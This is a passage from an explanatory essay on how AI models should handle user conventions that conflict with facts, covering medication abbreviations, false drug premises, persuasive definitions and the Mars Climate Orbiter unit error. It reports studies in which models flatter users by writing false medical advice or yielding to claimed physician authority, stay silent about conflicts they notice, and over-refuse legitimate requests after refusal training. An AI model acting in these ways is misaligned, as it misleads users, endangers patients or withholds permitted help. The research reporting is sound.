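| 1.0 mg | 1 mg | 10 mg | 1 mg |
| .5 mg | 0.5 mg | 5 mg | 0.5 mg |
| µg | microgram | milligram | mcg |
| OD | once daily | right eye | daily |
| MS | morphine sulfate | magnesium sulfate | the full name |

The first three mistakes each give a patient ten times the intended dose, as the leaflet in case C would. Confusing micrograms with milligrams causes a thousandfold overdose, as *Error Prone Abbreviations, Dose Expressions, Symbols, Drug Abbreviations and Stems* points out. Misreading "OD" has led people to put oral liquid medicines into patients' eyes.

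Nurses who know that "U" means units can still misread "4U" as 40, so defining the abbreviation at the top of the page would not help them. Other abbreviations are easy to read but have several meanings. "TAC" can stand for triamcinolone, a steroid, or tacrolimus, which suppresses the immune system. ISMP advises against acronyms with a dual meaning "even if defined in an order set" (a standard group of prescriptions). Someone who already associates the letters with another drug may never look at the definition.

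"M" resembles case B. Some people use it for a million, but it is also the Roman numeral for a thousand, and readers have mistaken each for the other. The recommended solution is to write out "million" or "thousand".

ISMP accepts that hospitals will keep some abbreviations. Anyone using an approved abbreviation should understand how others might misread it, and define it if it is uncommon. Staff can also use a coined name for a mixture, such as "magic mouthwash", if the ingredients are standardised and everyone who handles the order can easily look them up. Definitions in medicine are therefore useful mainly for names that people might not recognise, and much less so for marks that people think they have already understood.

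If a nurse asks a model to write a medication list with "U" for units, the model should write the list but spell out the word, as in "4 units", and say that it has done so. Unlike the machinery firm in case A, which might need "screw" to match its catalogue, the nurse loses almost nothing, because "units" means the same thing. The nurse's employer may even forbid "U", because the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, requires organisations to adopt a "Do Not Use" list that includes it. If the hospital's software accepts only "U", the model should tell the nurse that it won't use the abbreviation before it writes the list, because the software might reject an order that uses "units".

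Unsafe notation also causes trouble when a model reads it. "D/C" can mean "discharge" or "discontinue", so above a list of medicines it could introduce the ones a patient should take after leaving hospital or the ones the patient should stop taking. A model summarising the list should ask the person who wrote it which meaning they intended.

### A false claim built into a request

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, tested how models respond when a request treats a drug's brand name and generic name as two different drugs. Tylenol is a brand of acetaminophen (paracetamol), but in an example from Mass General Brigham's *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts*, the user says that Tylenol has new side effects and asks for a note telling people to take acetaminophen instead.

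The user does not define anything, but the advice depends on the two names meaning different drugs. This is the reverse of case C, where the user treats two different doses as one.

The researchers chose 50 drugs, from very common names to rarer ones, and asked five models for a persuasive letter about each. The models could match brand and generic names almost perfectly, so they had the knowledge to spot the mistake. The researchers then repeated the requests with prompts that also gave permission to refuse and a reminder to recall the facts about the drugs. The table shows how many of the 50 requests each model refused.

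| Model | Original request | With both additions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 47 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 31 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 21 | 46 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 3 | at least 33 |

The three GPT models therefore complied with every original request, the smaller Llama model with 94%, and the larger Llama model with 58%. Mass General Brigham's press release gives 42% as the lowest compliance rate, but in the paper 42% is the share of requests that the larger Llama model refused.

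When given permission to refuse alone, GPT-4 refused 32 requests and GPT-4o refused 31, but the permission made little difference to the Llama models. These results suggest that the GPT models could often detect the problem but treated writing the letter as their only option. A developer can remove some of the pressure to comply by adding one sentence to the prompt. The reminder about drug facts is harder to use in practice, because a developer would have to predict which facts future requests will get wrong.

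A model that refuses a request should also explain why. With both additions, the smaller Llama refused 33 requests without identifying the mistake, so a user who thought Tylenol and acetaminophen were different drugs would have gone on thinking so. That belief is dangerous because someone who holds it may take both, and an accidental overdose can cause severe liver injury. *MedPRESS* (2026), a set of test conversations in which patients put pressure on a model, includes a user who wants to combine two products that both contain acetaminophen, which the model should not endorse.

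Writing the letter and explaining the mistake only to the user would not protect patients, for the same reason as in case C. The model should decline to write the false advice and offer a correct version saying that both names refer to the same drug and that switching from one to the other will not avoid its side effects.

Before declining, the model should consider whether the user has a real recall in mind. A contaminated batch or an inactive ingredient could affect a branded product but not the generic, and advice to switch would then make sense. The model can ask whether the problem is with the drug or with one manufacturer's tablets.

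That possibility matters because training a model to refuse false claims can also make it refuse true ones. Chen and colleagues trained two of the models on 300 examples of good refusals, then tested them on 100 requests about cancer drugs. GPT-4o-mini's refusals rose from 12 to 100, and the smaller Llama's from 30 to 99. The trained models complied with only 15 and 12 of 20 legitimate requests, though the researchers conclude that the training did not lead to excessive refusal. Ten of those 20 requests concerned real drug recalls, and a model that won't help announce a recall may leave patients taking a faulty product. The models explained their refusals, however, and 20 requests are too few for a reliable rate.

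*Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) found that systems that check questions for false assumptions gave worse answers to ordinary questions, because their fact-checking was weak and rejected too many assumptions it could not prove. A model should therefore not treat a claim as false just because it cannot confirm it.

### Whether newer models still give in

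Chen and colleagues tested models released in 2023 and 2024. Related experiments suggest that the best current models are much better at rejecting obvious nonsense but still accept some plausible errors.

*The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) tested nine models in the role of a clinician whose patient believed in a wrong diagnosis. When the patient named an invented condition, Claude Sonnet 5 never adopted it as its leading diagnosis, GPT-5.6 Luna did in 2.8% of cases, and Gemma-3-27B did in 50%. When the patient named a real condition that resembled the correct one, the models adopted it 32.1% of the time on average, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so 15.7% of the time. The claim in case C is plausible in the same way, because two strengths of one drug differ only in dose.

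Whether a model accepts a false claim also depends on when the user makes it and who the user claims to be. Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, ran 1.2 million trials with five open models and 500 medical questions. The models accepted a false claim in 2.53% of trials when it came with the question, and in 6.99% when the user raised it after the model had answered correctly. In these later challenges, the odds of giving in were 2.6 times as high for a user who claimed to be a physician as for a layperson. A model that rightly declines to write the leaflet in case C may therefore give in if the user replies, "I'm a doctor, and the tablets are interchangeable."

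Citing invented sources made the models more likely to accept a false claim that came with the question, but less likely to accept one that challenged an earlier answer, apparently because they examined the evidence more closely when challenged. Putting the correct answer in the model's instructions helped in both cases, but the models still gave in to 6.30% of the challenges.

A model's resistance to pressure in one area does little to predict its resistance in another. In simulated emergency consultations, *SycoEval-EM* (2026) found that GPT-5 refused every unjustified request for opioids or antibiotics but gave in to 52% of requests for a CT scan. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) reports that two more recent models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, also gave in occasionally under pressure.

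None of these experiments involved asking a model to accept a definition, so they do not give a failure rate for case C. But they suggest that a test of a model's judgement about conventions should include plausible false claims and a user who argues back.

### Words that keep their approval

Some definitions change what a word covers but rely on readers to keep feeling the same way about it. The philosopher Charles Stevenson called these persuasive definitions, and his first example in *Persuasive Definitions* (1938) is the word "culture". CNRS's *Definition (4): Persuasive Definition* retells a dialogue in which two people judge a friend. One lists gaps in the friend's education, conversation and literary references, and concludes that the friend lacks culture. The other replies that true culture means imagination and originality, which the friend has. The second speaker disputes none of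 the gaps, but shifts the praise in the word "culture" to those two qualities.

*Persuasive Definition* (Aberdein, 1998) quotes a joke by the novelist Aldous Huxley about brewers who praise "true temperance", which turns out to mean a bottle of claret with each meal and three double whiskies after dinner. A definition like this affects what readers approve of, but it may imply nothing new about how much anyone drinks, so the conservativeness test can miss it.

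Businesses have a similar reason to call a cost "non-recurring", because investors may then disregard it. Under the SEC's rules, a company cannot use the term if it had a similar cost in the past two years or is reasonably likely to have one in the next two. It may still be able to leave the cost out of an adjusted profit figure, as long as it does not use the term.

Persuasive definitions are not always dishonest. Aberdein mentions a remark attributed to Gandhi, that in a true victory the defeated side does not hate the victor. Listeners can recognize this as a moral argument and reject it. The philosopher Keith Burgess-Jackson proposed that a persuasive definition is legitimate if it settles only borderline cases and has a theory behind it. Aberdein objects that the theory can create the doubt about which cases are borderline, so almost any definition would pass. He thinks the definer must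 say which theory the new meaning comes from and justify the change. If an argument depends on the new meaning, readers are also entitled to know why the definer did not invent a new word.

A model can test whether a stipulated word is only a label by imagining an arbitrary term in its place. Suppose a company tells the model to call packaging "recyclable" whenever a suitable plant could process the material, even if no such plant exists near its customers. In an internal database, "type R" would work just as well, so the model can use the company's word. On the packet, "type R" would be useless to the company, because it wants the approval that shoppers give to "recyclable".

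Disclosure can be enough in a policy paper, where readers see the definition and the argument for it before they judge the claim. It is much less likely to work on the front of a packet, where many shoppers will read only the word "recyclable". The model should decline to put that word there and offer an accurate description, such as "recyclable only at specialist plants". It can still help the company argue openly for a broader definition, which Hitchcock calls advocating.

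Users may also relabel a harmful request to disguise it, but a new name does not change what they are asking for.

### When ignoring the convention is worse

The Mars Climate Orbiter was lost because people did not follow a good convention, whereas in the earlier cases the convention itself was the problem. NASA launched the spacecraft in December 1998 to study the weather on Mars. It cost $125 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mars Probe Lost Due to Simple Math Error*.

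NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) explains what went wrong. The orbiter used spinning wheels to control which way it pointed. Sunlight pushing on its lopsided solar array gradually built up momentum in the wheels, so the spacecraft regularly fired small thrusters to remove it. Each firing also changed its course slightly. Ground software calculated the size of each push, called an impulse, and navigators used the results to work out where the spacecraft was going.

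The written specification required impulses in newton-seconds, but the software supplied them in pound-force seconds. One pound of force equals about 4.45 newtons, so an impulse of 10 pound-force seconds is about 44.5 newton-seconds. The file would contain only the number 10, which the navigation software would read as 10 newton-seconds, less than a quarter of the true value.

Each error was small, but the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators had expected. The orbiter should have passed 226 km above Mars at its closest approach, and it could not have survived below 80 km. Later calculations put the actual height at 57 km. It either broke up in the atmosphere or flew on into an orbit around the Sun.

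The pound-force second is a legitimate unit, and nothing in the board's account suggests that the thruster data were wrong when read in that unit. Either unit would have worked if everyone had used it, or if the file had included a unit label. The navigators had no reason to convert the numbers because they expected the file to follow the specification. An unannounced departure from a trusted convention can therefore be more dangerous than having no convention, because without one somebody would have had to ask which unit the file used.

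The error was also hard to see. A factor of 4.45 in a table of small impulses might be harder to notice than a thousandfold error in a national debt. The navigators began using the files in April 1999 and noticed within a week that something was wrong. But they could directly measure only the spacecraft's motion towards or away from Earth, and the thrusters pushed mostly sideways. They discussed the discrepancies by email instead of using the formal system for reporting problems. Their estimate of the closest approach fell to between 150 and 170 km in the final week, and to as little as 110 km in the last hour. Engineers found the mismatch six days after losing the spacecraft.

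The board named the wrong units as the root cause but also listed eight contributing causes, including too few navigators, poor communication and inadequate testing of the ground software. It also found that the software's developers needed more training in following the specification, which suggests an oversight rather than a decision to use a better unit. A deliberate change would have misled the navigators just as much, because they had only the numbers.

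A model could cause the same kind of error. Suppose an engineer wants all pressures in bar, and the model copies "30" from an American manual that uses pounds per square inch. The correct figure is about 2.1 bar, so a program that reads the output as bar will use a pressure more than 14 times too high. This could happen even if everything the model knew about the equipment were correct.

The same reasoning favours keeping "screw" in case A while the firm considers the 12 doubtful places. Declining to write the leaflet in case C also departs from the user's instruction, but the user finds out immediately, and no patient takes the wrong dose in the meantime.

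## How a model should flag a conflict

A model that notices a conflict between a user's convention and its own knowledge can comply silently, comply and add a note, ask before starting, or decline the affected part of the task. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, most models complied silently far too often, and telling them to point out problems made many object to requests that had none. The best response depends mostly on how much harm a misunderstanding would probably do and whether the user will read a warning.

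### Models notice more conflicts than they mention

In *ConInstruct* (2025), He, Zhang and colleagues tested what models do when a request contradicts itself. They started with 100 requests for emails, plans, reviews and similar texts, each with requirements on content, keywords, phrases, length, format and style. They then added a requirement that conflicted with an existing one. For instance, one request requires an email of exactly five sentences and later requires at least ten.

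The researchers first asked 18 models whether each request contained a conflict. They graded the answers by F1 score, which falls both when a model misses a conflict and when it reports one that isn't there. DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.5% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 87.3%, while always answering "yes" would have scored about 66%. Claude's results are consistent with catching nearly every conflict but also reporting conflicts in 26 of the 100 requests that had none.

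The researchers then gave models the contradictory requests as ordinary tasks. When a request contained one or two conflicts, GPT-4o wrote the text without mentioning them 97.5% of the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mentioned them most often, but still in only 45% of cases. It asked for clarification in 36% of cases, and in 9% it chose a solution and said so.

These conflicts are between two instructions, whereas a stipulated convention usually conflicts only with the model's own knowledge. An email can't have both exactly five sentences and at least ten, so a model that doesn't flag the conflict has always broken a requirement without telling the user. But a model can use "billion" for 10<sup>12</sup> throughout a report without breaking any requirement, so it may be right not to mention the conflict. *ConInstruct* shows that models often fail to report conflicts they can detect, but it can't show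 whether they can tell which conflicts are worth reporting.

Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) also found the same gap between noticing a conflict and mentioning it. In *Silent Arbitration*, they gave five small and mid-sized models two opposed roles at once, such as representing both the buyer and the seller. The models acknowledged the conflict in 72% of answers when asked about it directly, but in only 22% of answers to ordinary tasks.

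*Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (Pandey, 2026) tested agents whose saved notes about a user contradicted a company's written procedure, for example by naming a different server for new software. In 89% of 1,383 runs, the agents did not mention the contradiction. When they acted by calling a tool, they wrote no text 98.8% of the time. A company that wants its agents to flag conflicts may therefore have to require a message with each action.

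### False claims inside ordinary tasks

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, studied a case closer to a conflict between an instruction and a model's knowledge. They wrote 300 requests that each contained a false claim. One request was for the features of Tesla's Model S when it "first launched in 2008", although the car reached customers in 2012. When given only the requests, eight models corrected between 80% and 99% of the claims.

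The researchers then put each request into up to ten more realistic versions, which added details about the user, a format or length, and wording that discouraged comment, such as "no disclaimers needed". They counted a correction as suppressed if a model corrected the claim in the bare request but accepted it in at least one longer version. Suppression rates ranged from 19% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 90% for GPT-5.1.

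These rates look worse than what a user would typically experience because a model had ten chances to fail. In a separate test with one longer version of each request, six models stated the false claim as fact in 4% to 60% of cases, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 the lowest and DeepSeek-V3.2 the highest.

Wording that discouraged comment was a major reason that models accepted the claims. A mild instruction of this kind raised the acceptance rate by 10 percentage points on average, while details about the user raised it by less than half a point. GPT-5.1 accepted 90% of claims when the prompt told it to state the claim as fact without caveats, compared with 10% when the prompt only limited the length. Gemini 3 Flash accepted more claims with a limit of 3,000 words than with no limit, so lack of space was not the main problem.

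A user who writes "no disclaimers" usually wants text that is ready to paste, and may not know that it contains an error. The model can respect that wish by putting the correction outside the text. These requests resemble case C rather than case B because each depends on a factual claim.

### Asking too little and asking too much

Models also rarely ask what a user means. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten older models questions with several possible answers, such as "Who played Annie?", which depends on the film version. Most models classified well over half of these questions as ambiguous when asked to, but when answering them, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so only about 5% of the time.

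Agents that have a tool for asking questions ask more of them, but often late. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models worked on office tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2's first question came 43% of the way through the task and Claude's halfway through. If a model waited that long to ask about "billion", it might have to rewrite half the report.

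Stating an assumption does not guarantee a better result. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave three research agents questions from which details had been removed. The agents usually failed to notice that anything was missing. When they did notice, they mostly stated an assumption and carried on. In three of four conditions, these answers lost more quality than those from agents that had noticed nothing.

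One likely reason is that the agents noticed the most serious gaps. Another is that the researchers scored the finished answer, so no user could read the stated assumption and correct it.

The obvious remedy is to tell models to check for conflicts and ask about them. He, Zhang and colleagues tested this on four models, using requests with one conflict and requests with none.

| Model | Silent about a conflict, normal prompt | Silent about a conflict, told to check | Needless question, told to check |
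|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | 4% | 40% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98% | 4% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 18% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 93% | 16% | 22% |

Without the instruction to check, none of the models asked needless questions. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) reports a similar result for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. When told to point out false assumptions, the model challenged 74% of the questions that contained one, but also 57% of those that did not. For example, it wrongly said that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, "is not an antibiotic".

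The instruction made these models more willing to object but no better at telling when they should. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that prompted models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Training appears to work better. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) learned to ask about 85.6% of vague instructions, and across vague and complete instructions together, it was right about whether to ask 84% of the time.

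### What silence, a note and a question cost

Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) described a way to decide when a program should interrupt. Its example, LookOut, read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut did nothing if the probability was low, asked the user if it was in between, and opened the calendar if it was high. The two thresholds depended on how useful the service would be and how annoying an unwanted calendar or question would be.

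*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to language models, weighing the expected benefit of an answer against the effort of giving it. In four kinds of task, including medical diagnosis and flight booking, the method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned rules.

A simple version for conventions needs five quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the user did not intend the conflict
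- *L*, the loss if the user did not intend it and nobody finds out in time
- *n*, the cost of reading a note
- *r*, the share of the loss that a note averts
- *a*, the cost of a question, assuming that the answer averts the whole loss

The expected costs of following the convention are then:

- in silence: *pL*
- with a note: *n* + *pL*(1 − *r*)
- after asking: *a*

A note is better than silence when *pLr*, the loss it would avert, is greater than *n*, the burden of reading it. Asking is better than a note when *pL*(1 − *r*), the loss a note would fail to avert, is greater than *a* − *n*, the extra burden of a question.

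Suppose a note takes half a minute to read and prevents 80% of the loss, while a question takes five minutes of the user's time, including the interruption. The table shows the expected time lost, in minutes.

| *p* | *L* | Silence | Note | Question | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60 | 6 | 1.7 | 5 | note |
| 0.1 | 600 | 60 | 12.5 | 5 | question |
| 0.005 | 60 | 0.3 | 0.56 | 5 | silence |
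| 0.9 | 60 | 54 | 11.3 | 5 | question |

The last row could describe a user who defines "billion" as 10<sup>11</sup>, which is almost certainly a typing error. An hour's work is at stake, as in the first row, but the error is so likely that the model should ask before it starts.

With these values of *n*, *r* and *a*, the best choice depends only on the expected loss, *pL*. Silence is best below 0.625 minutes, a note is best between 0.625 and 22.5 minutes, and a question is best above that. If the possible loss is an hour, a note is best for any *p* from about 1% to 37%, so a model can misestimate *p* by a lot and still choose correctly.

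That tolerance is useful because models estimate such quantities badly. Their stated confidence was a poor sign of whether a definition was missing, and *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) found that they also estimate the value of a question poorly. A model listed interpretations of a request, gave each a probability and predicted how possible answers would change those probabilities. Among the questions the system approved, the estimated value did not correlate with the value a judge later assigned. Simply limiting the number of questions gave better results for the same expected burden on the user.

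The correlation might have been higher if the comparison had included the rejected questions. Even so, a developer would be unwise to rely on the exact number a model calculates. The rule is more useful for sorting conflicts into those the model should leave unmentioned, mention in a note, or ask about, perhaps with a limit on questions.

Asking also takes longer when no one is there to answer. If a job would have to wait eight hours for the user to wake up, *a* is 480 minutes, and a note becomes the better choice in the second and fourth rows. The model should still wait for an answer if the next step could do serious harm or is hard to reverse, as developers' rules on confirmation generally require.

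### Adding the losses of other people

The rule so far includes only losses to the user that result from a mistake. In case B, the user may intend "billion" to mean 10<sup>12</sup>. Then *p* is zero and under the rule the model would say nothing, but outside readers will still misread the report.

Their expected loss therefore needs a separate term that does not depend on *p*. Suppose 300 people outside the office receive the report, and one in ten loses 20 minutes to a misread figure, for a total of 600 minutes. If a half-minute note has an even chance of persuading the user to define "billion" on the first page, and the definition prevents the misreadings, the note saves 300 minutes on average.

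Asking the user also helps less when other people would be harmed. The user in case C might confirm the instruction, and patients would be in as much danger as before. The user's saved time can't compensate for an overdose, because the patients take the risk. If outside readers would face serious harm even after the user confirmed the instruction, the model should decline the affected part, though it can usually write the rest.

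### How doctors respond to frequent warnings

The share of the loss that a note averts, *r*, will fall if users stop reading notes. Hospitals have long had this problem with prescribing software, which warns doctors about allergies and dangerous drug combinations. Doctors often override the warnings. At two large academic medical centres, they overrode 83.3% of drug-allergy alerts in 2004 and 87.6% in 2013, according to *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*.

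A doctor who overrides a drug interaction alert may still have taken it into account. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, examined 7,098 alerts at a hospital in Medina, where doctors overrode 92.2% of them. The most common reasons doctors gave were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%). Some may have picked a convenient reason from the list, but others had probably read the warning and acted on it.

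*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined why clinicians stop responding to reminders, using about 1.3 million that 112 primary care clinicians had received for vaccinations and similar care. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any of them. More than a quarter of the reminders were repeats for the same patient in the same year. Acceptance was 10% lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats.

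Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians did not become less responsive to six newly introduced reminders as the months passed. They cite an earlier study of alerts about clinical trials that did find such a decline, so familiarity may matter in some settings. Their own study was observational, and clinicians who saw many repeats may have differed in other ways, but it still gives a good reason to cut repetition first.

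Doctors are more likely to accept a warning that tells them something specific and new. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 warnings about giving common painkillers to patients who break them down slowly because of their genes. Doctors accepted 63% of the warnings. The rate was 40% for patients who had taken such a drug before and, by subtraction, about 96% for the rest. If a patient had taken one before, doctors had a reason to think they already knew how the patient would react.

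Likewise, a user who has defined "billion" as 10<sup>12</sup> in ten earlier reports gains little from another note about it. If the user has learned to skip these notes after seeing so many, *r* might drop from 0.8 to 0.2. In the first row of the cost table, a note would then lose 5.3 minutes, almost as much as silence and slightly more than a question. The user would also be more likely to skip the model's next warning, which might concern a dose.

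A model should mention a conflict once, listing all the places it affects together. It should raise it again only if something important has changed, such as a report for colleagues becoming a press release. If the user never answered, one reminder when delivering the work is reasonable, as translators do with open queries.

Hospitals have also tried sorting alerts by severity so that the serious ones stand out. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that this has so far proved feasible only in single-site studies. A model can easily sort its flags the same way, by putting a warning about a dose above its answer and a remark about terminology below it.

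### What to write and where to put it

Ideally, a model should flag a conflict when the convention is first used, before the user has built anything on it. If the model needs an answer, it should ask before it starts. The flag should name the term, give both meanings and point to a place where the difference matters. The user can then check the model's claim, which is important because models object to many things that are correct. The flag should also include what the model has done, so a user who is happy with it doesn't have to reply.

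The model should put the flag in the chat or a separate notes field. A definition that outside readers need may belong in the document itself. If the model is writing a new report, it can include the definition and tell the user. If it is only translating or editing, it should suggest the wording and let the user decide.

In case A, a poor flag would be "Some technical terms may be inaccurate. Please consult a professional translator." It could accompany any translation, and it sends the firm looking for a problem that the model has already found. Twelve separate comments saying "possible wrong term" would be little better. A good flag would be:

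> I translated "Schraube" as "screw" throughout, as your glossary requires. In 12 places, listed below, the drawing shows a nut, so the part is a bolt. A fitter who reads "screw" there may leave out the nut. Would you like me to use "bolt" in those places?

In case B, a poor flag would be "A billion is actually 10<sup>9</sup>, not 10<sup>12</sup>." It treats a choice of words as a factual mistake and doesn't say which meaning the report uses. Adding "(non-standard usage)" to every figure would be worse, because it would fill the report with warnings that never explain the usage. If the user has asked the model to edit an existing report, a good flag would be:

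> "Billion" means 10<sup>12</sup> throughout the report, as you asked. Most English-speaking readers will take it as 10<sup>9</sup>, so the debt of "3 billion euros" on page 2 will look a thousand times too small to them. If people outside your office will read the report, you could add this to page 1: "In this report, one billion is a million million (10<sup>12</sup>)."

The model can leave out the flag if only the user and two colleagues who chose the convention will see the report. The wholesaler's tally of packs doesn't need a flag either.

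In case C, writing the leaflet as instructed and adding "Please check this with a healthcare professional" in the chat would be a poor response, because the patient would never see the warning. Replying only "I can't give medical advice" would protect patients from this version of the leaflet, but the user would not learn what was wrong and might write the same claim by hand. The model should put its explanation above the leaflet, where the user is least likely to miss it:

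> I left out the statement that the 5 mg and 50 mg tablets are equivalent. Patients would think they can swap them, and a 50 mg tablet contains ten times the dose. The leaflet below describes the two strengths separately. If you meant that both contain the same drug, I can add that. If the approved product information allows patients to switch, could you send me the passage?
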